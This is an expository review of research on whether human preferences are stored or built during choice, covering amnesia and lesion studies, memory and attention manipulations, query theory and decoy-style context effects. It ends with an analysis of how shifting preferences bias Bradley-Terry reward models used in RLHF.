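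People with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe show a different pattern. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, fitted a DDM to choices between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. The 13 patients had noisier evidence than healthy people but were no slower. When they chose against their own average ranking, they took 4.8 seconds, while healthy people took 6.4 seconds making the same kind of choice. This pattern is closer to the second row of the table.

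The results from the patients with amnesia fit both views, since slow and poor retrieval of a stored value would look the same as trouble finding memories to build one from. Bakkour and colleagues also fitted a model without accumulation, in which people choose quickly when they strongly like or dislike one of the snacks and otherwise choose slowly and at random. It did worse than the DDM for healthy people but captured at least one feature of the patients' response times, so the patients may not have been accumulating evidence in the usual way.

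To separate the two views, it would help to know whether the damage shifts preferences in a particular direction or only makes choices less consistent. This experiment can't show that, because the patients rated the snacks years after the damage. If a patient can no longer recall how filling different foods are, neither the ratings nor the choices will reflect it, so the two will agree even though the patient's preferences have changed. The patients' ratings may also have been less reliable than other people's, which would make their choices look less consistent than they were but would not explain why the patients chose slowly.

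Another limitation of the colour task is that it requires no knowledge about food. If the patients were also slow to say which of two snacks has more calories, they would have trouble comparing remembered details in general, and the problem would have little to do with value.

### Circular choices between candy bars

Enkavi, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions*, avoided the problem with ratings by comparing choices only with each other. They tested 31 people with epilepsy and hippocampal damage, 30 people with epilepsy that originated outside the temporal lobes, and 30 healthy people. Everyone chose between pairs of candy bars and, as a control, picked the larger of two numbers. The researchers counted how often three choices formed a circle, such as Rolo over Bounty, Bounty over Mars, and Mars over Rolo. Two of the eight possible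 patterns are circular, so random choices would produce circles 25% of the time.

| Group | Circular choices, candy bars | Circular choices, numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal damage | 6.07% | 0.50% |
| Other epilepsy | 3.37% | 1.00% |
| Healthy | 2.75% | 0.14% |

Among the 16 patients with usable scans, those with more damage made more circular choices (rank correlation 0.68). The patients with hippocampal damage were also slower, so rushing doesn't explain their inconsistency. But comparing numbers was much easier than choosing candy, as the researchers acknowledge, and the damage might impair any difficult choice.

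Enkavi and colleagues interpret the result as support for constructed preferences, but fixed values and noisy retrieval would be enough to explain it. In their own simulation, they reproduced the patients' rate of circular choices by giving each bar a fixed utility and adding random error that made up about 30% of the total.

Yu and colleagues point out that counting circular choices can't show whether preferences are inherently circular, because someone whose ranking of the options varies from choice to choice will make some circular choices even if every ranking is consistent. A better test uses the percentages from many repetitions. If a person ranks A above B 80% of the time and B above C 80% of the time, both rankings must hold together at least 60% of the time, so the person should choose A over C at least that often. Yu and colleagues had people make each of ten choices 15 times in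 each category. The patients with frontal damage made more circular choices than healthy people in a separate set of pairs (9.9% against 5.7%), but they passed all 39 tests, so their preferences were unstable rather than inherently circular.

The same test on people with hippocampal damage could reveal comparisons that no set of overall values can produce. If they passed, this would not show that values are stored, because a person who builds a new but consistent ranking for every choice would pass too.

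Enkavi and colleagues ran a check that is relevant to the snack data Zylberberg and colleagues reanalysed. They found that three choices were more likely to form a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) when they were further apart in the session, as one would expect if values drift over time. People might also choose consistently over short gaps because they remember their recent choices, but then the effect should have been weaker in patients with poor memory, and the study detected no difference.

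### Changing which memories come to mind

Experiments with healthy people can test for a shift in preferences more directly, because researchers can make some memories easier to recall after people have stated their preferences. In *Memory accessibility affects choice behavior in value-based decision making*, Xue, Bakkour and Shohamy had 34 people rate 60 foods. The participants then repeatedly recalled memories of some foods, such as eating or discussing them, and suppressed memories of others. Their later choices between two foods they had practised recalling agreed less with their ratings than their choices between foods they had not practised with. Suppressing memories also reduced agreement, but only marginally. Neither kind of practice had a significant overall effect on response times.

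If recall only gave people better access to a stored value, one might expect their choices to become more consistent. The drop in consistency suggests that the new memories changed what people based their choices on. But Xue and colleagues had predicted a drop in both conditions, because extra memories can conflict and missing ones leave people with too little to go on, and this made their prediction easy to confirm. They also did not report a second round of ratings, so the choices might have closely matched an updated opinion of the foods.

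Reminders allow a more precise test because they can bring back one particular experience. According to UC Irvine's *Memory in Action* (2018), the abstract of a talk, incidental reminders of individual past choices influence later ones. Duncan and Shohamy (2016) used a broader reminder, showing people familiar or new scenes just before they chose between cards, some of which had appeared before. They predicted that the familiar scenes would make people rely more on memory. In these tasks, people are mostly estimating which option will pay best. If a reminder changes that estimate, it shows that memories supply evidence and that the sample of memories can be biased, but the payoff doesn't depend on what the person recalls.

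People can also favour an option merely because they remember it well. Gluth and co-workers had people learn where on a screen snacks belonged and then choose between two locations. *Cognitive and neural principles of a memory bias on preferential choices*, a review of this research, concludes that people compare the options in a single process biased towards whatever they remember more vividly. *Influences of familiarity and recollection on value-based decision-making* cites several studies in which people preferred options they could recollect, even when these were worth no more than the average alternative.

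This shift is in a particular direction, so random noise in retrieval can't explain it. A readout theorist could still argue that choosing a forgotten snack is a gamble, which people with fixed values may dislike. That explanation works less well for other studies cited in the article, in which people valued items from a list less if they had forgotten them. But people also remember valuable things better, so part of that difference may have existed before they forgot anything.

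Biderman and Shohamy (2021), in *Memory and decision making interact to shape the value of unchosen options*, studied how memory affects the value of options people have rejected. In five experiments with 612 people in total, participants played art dealers and chose one painting from each pair to sell at auction. They later learned which of their chosen paintings had made a profit, but learned nothing about the rejected ones.

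In the largest experiment, with 235 people, participants then chose between two rejected paintings. In only 43% of these choices did they pick the painting that had been rejected for a profitable one, where 50% would mean no effect. A painting gained value when the one chosen over it had failed. Only 22 people said they had reasoned this way, and the effect remained when the researchers excluded them. The effect was also stronger in people who remembered the pairs better.

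A fixed value for each painting can't produce this pattern, but the participants were judging likely profits, not how much they liked the paintings. Someone who picks a colourful painting and sees it fail might reasonably conclude that buyers prefer dull ones, and so raise their estimate for the painting they rejected. It is also uncertain whether memory causes the pattern. In another experiment, Biderman and Shohamy showed some pairs six times and others twice. People remembered the frequent pairs better, but the effect on value was no larger.

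### Query theory

Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007 that people value an option by asking themselves a series of questions, or queries, about it. Memories retrieved for one query interfere with retrieving answers to the next, so the order of the queries affects the value. Columbia Business School illustrates the theory with a choice between a $40 gift card today and a $45 one in a week. Someone who first thinks of a book they want to read now will have more trouble thinking of reasons to wait.

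Johnson and his co-workers applied query theory to the endowment effect. People who have been given a mug typically want at least twice as much money to give it up as other people would accept instead of a mug. The usual explanation is that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. According to query theory, owners first think of reasons to keep the mug, while the others first think of reasons to take the money.

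This could double the price. Suppose a person starts from $3, each reason moves the price by 50 cents, and the first query brings up four reasons but the second only two. An owner adds $2 and subtracts $1, and so asks for $4. A non-owner subtracts $2 and adds $1, which gives $2. Both have the same memories of mugs, and both would arrive at $3 if they could retrieve all of them.

Johnson and his colleagues had people list their thoughts before naming a price. Owners and non-owners listed different thoughts, and these differences predicted their prices. The researchers then told people which kind of reason to list first. Reversing the natural order for owners and non-owners eliminated the gap between their prices, known as the endowment effect. Changing the order for people who owned nothing produced a similar gap.

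Manipulating the order of thoughts provides the strongest part of this evidence, because the listed thoughts alone could be justifications for a price the person already had in mind. It also shifts prices in a predictable direction, which unbiased noise around a stored value would not do. However, telling participants to start with a mug's advantages may suggest to them that the experimenter wants a high price.

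A rival explanation of the endowment effect does not require ownership to change how people value an item. Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues (2020), in *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market*, found in a meta-analysis and three experiments that owning something did not change people's beliefs about its quality or its appropriate market price. They propose that owners and buyers may name different prices because each wants a good deal. This could explain the ordinary gap between their prices, but it less easily explains a gap that depends only on the order of people's thoughts.

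As with the job and apartment experiments, a defender of stored values can call this a bias and say that the person misreads a stored value of $3 by $1. But $3 is only what the person would say if they retrieved everything, which they never do.

### Values put together in advance

*Proactive and reactive construction of memory-based preferences* (2025) found that people linked related memories before a choice when conditions favoured it, but waited until the choice when the options had many associations. People can therefore construct a value in advance and read it out when they choose. For familiar snacks, the readout view may describe most choices, while deliberation matters when the stored values are too close to decide between.

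Novel options provide a cleaner test, because nobody can have a stored value for something they have never seen. Karagoz and Bakkour (2026), in *Tracking sampling strategies during value construction to guide novel choice*, taught people how an object's shape, angle and colour related to rewards, then had them choose between new combinations. Each attribute was blurred until the person moved the mouse over it. People who work out a total for each object should look at each attribute about once, while people who compare the objects directly should go back and forth between them on one attribute at a time. In preliminary results, people went back and forth more when the objects looked similar on an attribute. In those cases they may be choosing without working out what either object is worth overall, although adding up the differences would lead to the same choice as comparing totals.

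Yang and Bhatia (2026), in *Dynamic attribute activation explains gaze biases in choice*, offer a memory-based explanation of why people tend to choose what they look at longer. In three studies, they tracked participants' eye movements while they thought aloud. Looking at an option brought its attributes to mind, which influenced the choice. The effect was weaker when the person's goal conflicted with how desirable the options were. The attentional DDM, by contrast, does not model what the person is thinking about.

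If a glance can determine which attributes a person considers, the evidence depends partly on where they happen to look, as the construction view suggests. But thinking aloud may encourage people to deliberate more than they normally would. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* also questions the usual assumption that gaze influences people before they have decided. Someone who has already settled on the orange may keep looking at it until they press the button, and reasons that come to mind during that time would play no part in the choice.

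## Testing whether values depend on the other options

A glance or a memory can bring an attribute to mind during a choice, and the presence of another option might do the same. But if values are fixed, adding a third option should not change which of the first two a person prefers. Researchers have tested this for about fifty years, mostly with products that differ on two attributes, focusing on three context effects.

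### Three effects with one set of cars

Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001), in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory*, illustrate all three effects with cars scored for economy and quality:

| Car | Economy | Quality | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | High quality |
| B | 3 | 1 | Economical |
| S | 0.85 | 3.2 | Much like A |
| C | 2 | 2 | Midway between A and B |
| D | 0.5 | 2.5 | Worse than A on both attributes |

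In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its buyers from the option it resembles. Suppose 55% of buyers prefer A to B. If S, an option similar to A, is added and A's buyers split evenly between A and S, each gets 27.5% and B leads with 45%.

In the compromise effect, buyers split evenly when offered any two of cars A, B and C, but choose C most often when offered all three.

The attraction effect is the strangest of the three, because adding D makes people more likely to choose A even though D is worse than A on both attributes. Researchers call D the decoy, A the target and B the competitor.

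A model with one fixed value per car and independent noise of equal size can't produce any of these effects. In the first example, a logit model predicts 35% each for A and S and 29% for B, so A stays ahead of B. In the second, the cars in every pair are chosen equally often, which implies that all three have equal values, so each should get a third of the choices.

The attraction effect rules out more models than the other two. If A has the highest noisy value of the three cars on a given occasion, its value is also higher than B's, so anyone who takes A from the three would also have taken it from the pair. Adding D therefore cannot raise A's share, a principle called regularity. This holds even if the errors are correlated, as long as D doesn't change the noisy values of A and B. Correlated errors can explain the other two effects. For example, if a buyer's interest in quality varies from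 day to day, the values of A and S rise and fall together, and S takes its buyers from A.

### How accumulation can produce the effects

Roe and colleagues extended decision field theory to choices among several options. It works like this:

1. At each moment, the person attends to one attribute. Attention switches at random. In the main simulations, it is on quality 45% of the time, on economy 43%, and otherwise on minor features.
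2. Each car gets a momentary advantage or disadvantage, which is its score on that attribute minus the average score of the other cars.
3. The model adds this number to the car's running total, which keeps 94% of its previous size.
4. Each total also pushes the other totals down by a fraction of its own size, 2.5% for similar cars and 0.1% for dissimilar ones. This is called lateral inhibition. A negative total pushes the others up.
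5. The person takes the first car whose total reaches a bound, or the one that is ahead when time runs out.

With A, B and D on offer, the second step gives these numbers:

| Attention on | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | +1.25 | −1.75 | +0.50 |
| Economy | −0.75 | +2.25 | −1.50 |
| Average, if attention is equal | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.50 |

A and B gain equally on average, and D falls behind. Inhibition breaks the tie between A and B. Once D's total is negative, it raises A's total, because A and D are similar, but hardly affects B's. The average totals eventually settle at about 9.2 for A, 4.2 for B and −12.2 for D. Without inhibition, A and B would both settle at 4.2. When Roe and colleagues simulated choices with equal attention to both attributes, adding D raised A's share of choices from 50% to 69%.

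The similarity effect arises because attention switches between quality and economy. When quality has had more attention, A and S are both ahead and split the choices, but when economy has had more, B is the only option ahead and is chosen. In one simulation, A was chosen over B 55% of the time when they were the only options, but adding S left A with 25% of the choices and B with 35%.

The compromise effect also depends on inhibition. C is average on both attributes, so its total moves mostly because of noise from minor features. When C's total rises, it pushes the totals for A and B down together, and C wins. When C's total falls, those for A and B both rise, and A and B split the wins. C won 48% of the simulated choices, against 27% and 25% for the other two.

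To produce the compromise effect, however, Roe and colleagues had to make the inhibition between A and C as strong as that between A and D, even though C is much further from A. In another simulation, they used only a third of that strength for a decoy about as far from A as C is. Psychological distance doesn't have to match distance in the scores, but the freedom to choose inhibition strengths this way makes it less impressive that one model produces all three effects.

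The theory also implies that stronger inhibition enlarges the attraction and compromise effects and weakens the similarity effect, so people who show the first two should show less of the third. Several studies have found this pattern, including *Rigorously Testing Multialternative Decision Field Theory Against Random Utility Models* (Berkowitsch, Scheibehenne and Rieskamp, 2014).

Similarity affects choices even between two options. A car T that scores 2.5 for economy and 1.1 for quality is close to B. Simulated buyers choose B over T 99% of the time but A over T only 77% of the time, as if B were worth more than A. Against a car close to A, they choose A 99% of the time and B 63% of the time, as if A were worth more. Experiments have found reversals of this kind. A DDM with fixed values and the same noise for every pair can't produce them, but they can occur without the values changing.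 Shifting attention affects similar options alike, so the difference between them fluctuates less and buyers choose the better one more reliably.

### Counting wins and rescaling values

Decision by sampling, a theory from the psychologist Neil Stewart and his co-workers, uses no scale of value. It proposes that people compare an attribute with other examples, in front of them or in memory, and count how often it wins. When A and B are the only cars, each wins one comparison. When D joins them, A beats D on both attributes and B beats D only on economy, so A has three wins and B has two. Simple counting gives the compromise C no advantage, so a later version adds the assumption that people compare similar values more often.

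Divisive normalization keeps the values but divides each of them by a constant plus the sum of all the values on offer. Suppose the constant is 1 and two snacks are worth 10 and 8. If a third snack is worth 1, the first two produce signals of 0.50 and 0.40. If the third is worth 7, the signals are 0.38 and 0.31. The gap shrinks, so the same noise causes more mistakes, but the better snack stays ahead. Normalizing overall values in this way therefore can't explain the attraction effect.

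Rescaling each attribute separately can let a decoy, D, shift the preference between A and B. *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice* describes a model in which the response to an attribute depends on the range of scores on offer. In a simple version, the difference between two options on an attribute is divided by the range of scores on that attribute. With A and B alone, A's lead in quality and B's lead in economy both count as 1. Adding D stretches the range of economy from 2 to 2.5, so B's lead counts as only 0.8, while A's still counts as 1. *A map of decoy influence in multialternative economic choice* reports that a single rule, which pushes attribute values away from those of rival options, can reproduce all three effects. Range adaptation in orbitofrontal neurons is probably too slow to be the mechanism, since a decoy can take effect within a single choice.

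### When the effects appear and when they reverse

The effects depend heavily on presentation. *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making* (Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, 2021) reviews experiments in which researchers showed the same table of options in two ways. People showed attraction and compromise effects and a reversed similarity effect when each option had its own row. When each option had its own column, they showed the similarity effect, little or no attraction effect and a reversed compromise effect. In a task where people had to pick the largest of three rectangles, the attraction effect appeared when the rectangles were close together in a line and reversed when they formed a triangle.

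The effects are also weaker when attributes are not given as numbers. Replacing a television's numerical rating for picture quality with actual pictures of varying sharpness eliminated the attraction effect. One study of snack choices found that people were less likely to pick the best snack when the third option was better, as divisive normalization predicts. Spektor and colleagues cite a failed replication and a similar task that showed the opposite effect, but researchers still disagree about the result.

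Time has a clearer influence. Deadlines weaken the attraction and compromise effects, while the similarity effect appears even when people have only 250 milliseconds. In eight experiments without deadlines, people's fastest choices showed a reversed attraction effect and their slower choices showed the usual one. This fits the idea that comparing the options creates the effect during the decision, because if the target's value were higher from the start, people should also favor it in their fast choices. But the similarity effect faded and eventually reversed in slower choices, which is hard to explain with current models.

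Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, varied several of these factors together in choices between apartments. They found an attraction effect across the conditions. Its size depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphs, but not on whether the layout grouped the information by apartment or by attribute. The influence of layout may therefore be less general than earlier studies suggested. They also describe cases where the effect did not appear with more natural options. A mouldy apple didn't make people choose a fresh apple over an orange, and decoys had no effect on choices between films.

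In pooled results, the evidence for violations of regularity seems weaker than the evidence for the context effects themselves. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that all three effects reliably changed how often people chose one option relative to another. But the attraction and compromise effects only weakly raised an option's share of all choices, and only a rise in that share violates regularity. An older meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found violations of regularity only when the decoy favoured the higher-quality brand. Models with fixed values and independent noise can't explain the results on either measure, but the evidence against models with correlated noise is weaker.

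Still, clear violations occur. In *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*, 37% of laypeople gave a ventilator to the second of two patients. When the options also included a third patient who was plainly a worse candidate than the second, 49% gave it to the second. These figures exclude people who failed an attention check. The study found no compromise effect.

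### When the winner of a first comparison gains value

People may compare three options by first comparing two, then comparing the winner with the third. *Choice-induced value updating reveals two paths to a decoy effect* proposes that winning the first comparison raises an option's value by an amount that differs from person to person.

Invented numbers show why the size matters. Suppose the target and competitor are equally good. The target beats the decoy 99% of the time, because it is plainly better, and the competitor beats the decoy 90% of the time. A large gain lets a previous winner beat an equal opponent 73% of the time. The target's overall share is then:

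| First comparison | No gain for the winner | Large gain for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor and decoy | 55% | 34% |
| Target and decoy | 50% | 72% |

With no gain, the target does best if the decoy and the competitor meet first, because it then has to win only once. With a large gain, it does best if it meets the decoy first, because an easy win gives it an advantage over the competitor.

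A preregistered experiment tested this by controlling which two options people compared first. As predicted, people with larger estimated gains showed stronger decoy effects when they compared the target with the decoy first. This is good evidence that an early comparison influences a later one. The design also largely avoids the artifact in the free-choice paradigm, since the first choice is so easy.

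Another possible explanation is that some people give the current winner a head start without valuing it more. The lottery experiment by Alós-Ferrer and Granic is a reason to take this seriously, since choosing a lottery over a plainly worse one didn't make people more likely to choose it later. If the decoy study did detect a change in value, the change may last only until the end of the decision. Asking people to price the target afterwards, without the other options present, could help separate the two explanations.

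In *Order matters*, Hu, Domenech and Pessiglione (2020) found a similar pattern without asking for a first choice. In three experiments, 92 people viewed three to six foods, films or music albums one at a time and then picked a favourite. They were more likely to pick the item they had rated highest if it came early. A model in which each new item competes with the current best, and the winner gains value, fitted better than models based on fixed values or on better memory for certain positions. The model had this advantage only when going back to earlier items was impossible or took time. When all the items reappeared together, people had less need to keep a running favourite.

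*A Self-directed Expanded Judgment Paradigm* (Rath, Srivastava and Srinivasan, 2026) offers a way to observe such comparisons directly. Participants unblur and judge one pair of options at a time, so the researchers can record or restrict these comparisons. The first experiment reproduced the attraction effect.

### Whether attention raises value

Decoys may also work by directing attention. In *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, decoys changed both which gambles people chose and how long they looked at each one. But gaze can follow preference, so researchers have to manipulate attention to find out whether it raises value.

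Pleskac, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value*, tested this with two flickering fields of dots, which they described as fish surfacing in two ponds. One group chose a pond to fish from and earned the number of fish that surfaced at the next moment. The other group judged which pond had more fish on average. All 61 participants saw the same kind of display, but the researchers regard only the first group's choices as based on preference.

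Before the dots appeared, a red dot flashed for 67 milliseconds on the left, on the right or in the centre. Although people knew the flash carried no information, they tended to look first at the side where it had appeared and to choose that side. Moving the flash from one side to the other shifted choices as much as 11.0 extra dots in the preference group and 8.0 in the judgement group, when each pond had 110 to 150 dots on average. The difference between the groups was 3.0 dots (95% interval 1.3 to 4.7), but about 2 among people who were equally good at telling the ponds apart.

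Nearly three quarters of the effect therefore also appeared in a purely perceptual task. The rest may reflect value, but the flash also made the preference group look at the flashed side for longer than the judgement group did, which could give that side more influence without raising its value. In a second study, the experimenters controlled how long each option was visible, and attention again affected preferences more than judgements, which makes looking time a less likely explanation.

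Even if attention raises an option's value, the increase may last only while the person looks at the option, as in the attentional DDM. To show that the values themselves changed, researchers would need to collect ratings after the flash, with attention controlled again.

### Arbitrary anchors on prices

A number unrelated to any of the options can influence how much people value them. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 students whether they would buy each of six products at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Nearly all the students still valued the keyboard more than a trackball, and a better wine more than a lesser one.

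Later experiments found much weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) reported that random anchors had very little influence on prices for ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated another of the 2003 experiments, in which people named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The keyboard result is therefore a poor guide to how much anchors can move a typical price.

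Even a large effect would be consistent with stored values. A student might know that the keyboard is worth more than the trackball, but know only roughly what each is worth, perhaps somewhere between $15 and $60. The anchor would then determine where in that range the answer falls. This fits the stable rankings, but the student would have no precise dollar value to read out.

### Whether only the comparison changes

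A defender of stored values can accept all three context effects. In multialternative decision field theory, the decoy changes only how the options are compared. The options' scores for quality and economy stay the same, and so does the average attention to each attribute.

In these experiments, however, the buyer can usually see the scores and doesn't need to store them. The buyer supplies the weights on economy and quality, so a defender of stored values has to claim that these weights are stable. If they are, weights estimated from choices between two cars should predict choices among three, using the same comparison rule for every set. Someone who chose A because of D should not favour A any more than before when later choosing between A and a new car, with D absent, and should not be willing to pay more for A either.

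Prices provide some support for this. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* reports 22 studies in which context effects, including the attraction effect, were generally weaker when people stated prices than when they chose. One study compared two macarons with three delivered a week later. When the first delivery was immediate, 43% of people chose the three macarons, and when it was almost a year away, 88% did. The prices people stated implied that 76% preferred three in the first case and 88% in the second. If delay changed the value of a macaron, one would expect the prices to shift about as much as the choices.

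But the researchers' explanation is that naming a price makes people think of what similar goods cost, which dilutes the influence of the options in front of them. On that account, the price also depends on other goods, and it is steadier only because market prices stay the same when the experimenter changes the options. The researchers' tests support this, since the advantage of prices depended on whether the products had attributes that track market prices, such as the size of an apartment.

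Another version of the defence treats the decoy as information about a fixed value. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* shows that context effects can arise in someone who calculates values with error but can also see which option is better on each attribute. Suppose cars' values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a buyer can't yet tell what any car is worth. Learning that A is better than another randomly drawn car raises the best estimate of A's value by 0.56. D provides this information about A but not about B, which beats D on only one attribute.

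This account predicts smaller effects in people who know the products well, because they learn little from a decoy. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* found such a difference in British wine purchases. Shoppers favoured wines that were both better and cheaper than others in the set, but frequent buyers did so far less. The data are observational, so frequent buyers may differ from other shoppers in ways besides knowledge. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* adds experimental evidence that the attraction effect is larger when the manipulated feature better predicts the outcome people care about.

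Options that people can't choose may be informative too. *Valuations of target items are drawn towards unavailable decoy items* reports that people valued products more highly when the products around them were more valuable, and attributes this to prior expectations. If expectations are the cause, the effect should be largest in fast choices, as in the Bayesian hybrid. The effect was significant only in the fastest choices.

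The claim that "only the comparison changed" is therefore testable if the researcher fixes the weights and the comparison rule in advance, or if a defender of stored values can specify what people learn from the decoy and who already knows it. If the researcher has to fit new weights or new inhibition every time the options move from rows to columns, the claim is just construction under another name. The stored quantities would no longer predict what the person chooses, and a construction theorist could describe the same model as building a preference from the attributes on display.

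The defence is more plausible for snacks, because the screen shows no score for taste and adding a third snack has not reliably affected choices between the other two.

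## What choices can teach a system that learns human values

Developers who train AI systems on human judgments, like researchers who study snack choices, see what people choose and want to know what those people value. A preference learner is a statistical or AI system that infers people's values from their choices or ratings. Most assume that these values stay fixed while people answer. If people revise their values as they choose, the system may learn values that they held only on one day or only when asked in one way.

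### From comparisons to rewards

The best-known preference learners are the reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response a score, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

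The link between numbers and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the chance that an annotator picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When options A and B have equal rewards, the model gives a 50% chance of picking A. The chance is 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. This difference in reward equals the natural logarithm of the odds of picking A, so it is measured in logits. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between rewards. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

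*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) points out that this is the DDM's choice formula without the response times. In the notation used earlier, the Bradley-Terry lead equals 2kΔvB/σ², so it depends on both the difference in value and the person's caution. With k and σ set to 1, someone with a value difference of 1 and a bound of 1 takes the better option 88% of the time, and so does someone with a value difference of 0.5 and a bound of 2. A Bradley-Terry fit gives both people a lead of 2, although the first sees twice as large a difference in value.

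A reward model of this kind is based on the same assumptions as the simplest readout model, that each response has one fixed reward and that errors are independent. Developers don't have to believe that anyone stores such values, but if the assumptions fail, it is unclear what the fitted rewards measure.

### What response times add

Choices reveal little about the strength of a clear preference. With the DDM settings used earlier, the numbers are:

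| Value difference | Chance of taking the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 s |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 s |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 s |

Raising the value difference from 2 to 4 hardly changes the choices but nearly halves the decision time. If a choice of A scores 1 and a choice of B scores −1, the average score divided by the average decision time equals kΔv/B, the drift rate divided by the bound. For a value difference of 2, that is 0.96/0.48, or 2.

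Sawarni and colleagues based a training method on this ratio. They proved that when rewards are a weighted sum of known features, the error of a fit to choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method's error grows only polynomially. Their method also did better in a test on a large set of AI-generated images. But they simulated the choices and response times with a DDM, so the test shows how much response times could help if people behave exactly as the DDM predicts.

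In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan used 100 real choices per person between less money now and more money later to predict 40 further choices, with an average error of 6%. Adding response times improved the predictions and changed the inferred preferences, making people look more patient.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing that they would get one food from the chosen pair at random. Given 16 choices by a person who was not in its training data, a small language model predicted that person's other choices with 63.1% accuracy without response times and 70.5% with them. When the model received four choices, response times added about 2 points. Sun, Xu and Wei also prove that a simplified network can't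 adapt correctly to some new people from choices alone, however many it receives. This limit seems to come from the network, not the choices, because a logistic regression on one person's choices would recover the Bradley-Terry weights with enough data.

Response times are harder to use when people compare text. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that an annotator's faster choices reflect stronger preferences than the same annotator's slower ones. In simulations, the method performed as well as a Bradley-Terry fit while using 61% to 83% as much data. But response times did not help when 227 crowdworkers compared real language-model responses. The workers also had to state how strong each preference was and justify it, which probably obscured the time they took to decide. Reading adds to the problem because it can take far longer than deciding. When Kaufmann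 and colleagues ranked comparisons by how well four annotators agreed, the reward model's score on a standard benchmark rose by 3.0 points.

All of these methods assume that the difference in utility between two options is fixed for each person. Sun, Xu and Wei mention that one person's judgments can shift with experience, context and goals, but their model gives each type of person a single set of weights.

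### When values shift between sessions

Suppose someone's preference for A over B averages 1 logit but shifts from session to session, perhaps because of mood or fatigue. Each shift lasts the whole session and is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5.

Without any shifts, the person would pick A 73% of the time. With them, the person picks A 67% of the time over many sessions. The probability curve flattens near 100%, so a shift of +1.5 raises the chance of picking A by 19 percentage points, while a shift of −1.5 lowers it by 35. A pooled Bradley-Terry fit turns 67% into a lead of about 0.71 (a common approximation gives 0.75). The true average lead is 1, so the fit understates it by more than a quarter.

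This matters mainly because some preferences are steadier than others, so leads shrink by different proportions. A lead of 0.8 that never shifts would look larger than this lead of 1, and the system would overrate whatever people feel consistently about.

More comparisons in the same session don't help. If the shift is −1.5, the person prefers B by half a logit that day, and further questions only measure this more precisely. The lead is negative in about a quarter of sessions. The table shows how far the observed share of choices for A typically falls from the long-run 67%:

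| Total choices | Sessions | Standard error of the share for A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 28 points |
| 100 | 1 | 25 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 25 points |
| 100 | 10 | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8 points |
| 100 | 100 | 5 points |

A hundred choices spread over ten sessions are much more informative than a thousand choices in one session. A single choice in each of 100 sessions gives the most accurate estimate of the share, but it can't show that the lead shifts between sessions, because a person with a fixed lead of 0.71 would produce the same data.

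Repeated choices within a session can show whether the lead varies between sessions. In this example, two choices between A and B agree 68% of the time if they come from the same session and 56% of the time if they come from different ones. With a fixed lead of 0.71, both figures would be 56%. A model with a separate shift for each session can use this difference to recover the lead's average of 1 and standard deviation of 1.5. It still can't predict the next session's shift, so its best forecast is right 67% of the time in a new session, compared with 77% when that session's lead is known.

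Response times can correct the shrinkage but not the shift. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* derives a formula for anonymous annotators with different tastes. The formula turns each choice and its response time into an unbiased estimate of the drift behind it, so the average of these estimates approaches the average drift however much the drifts vary. The same mathematics applies to one person on different days, and in the example it would give the correct lead of 1. Dividing the average score by the average time would give only 0.81, because close decisions take longest and so get the most weight. But if all the data come from one session, even the better formula gives only that session's lead.

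The formula also requires everyone to have the same bound and the value difference to stay constant during each choice. The researchers tested it on 98 people's choices between money now and money later. Its estimate was slightly closer to the average of the individual preferences than the estimate from a fit to choices alone, with a cosine similarity of about 0.998 versus 0.994 (1 means that two sets of weights have identical proportions).

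Variation between people can even reverse which option a model infers they prefer on average. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A by 2 logits and 40% prefer B by 5. On average, B is ahead by 0.8 logits, but annotators pick A 53% of the time, so a model fitted to their pooled choices favours A. The same happens if the percentages are how often one person is in each of two moods.

Trying to collect data efficiently may make the problem worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that select the comparisons and annotators expected to provide the most information about the reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, other things being equal, a choice is most informative when both options are about equally likely to be chosen, but a small shift in values can also reverse such a choice.

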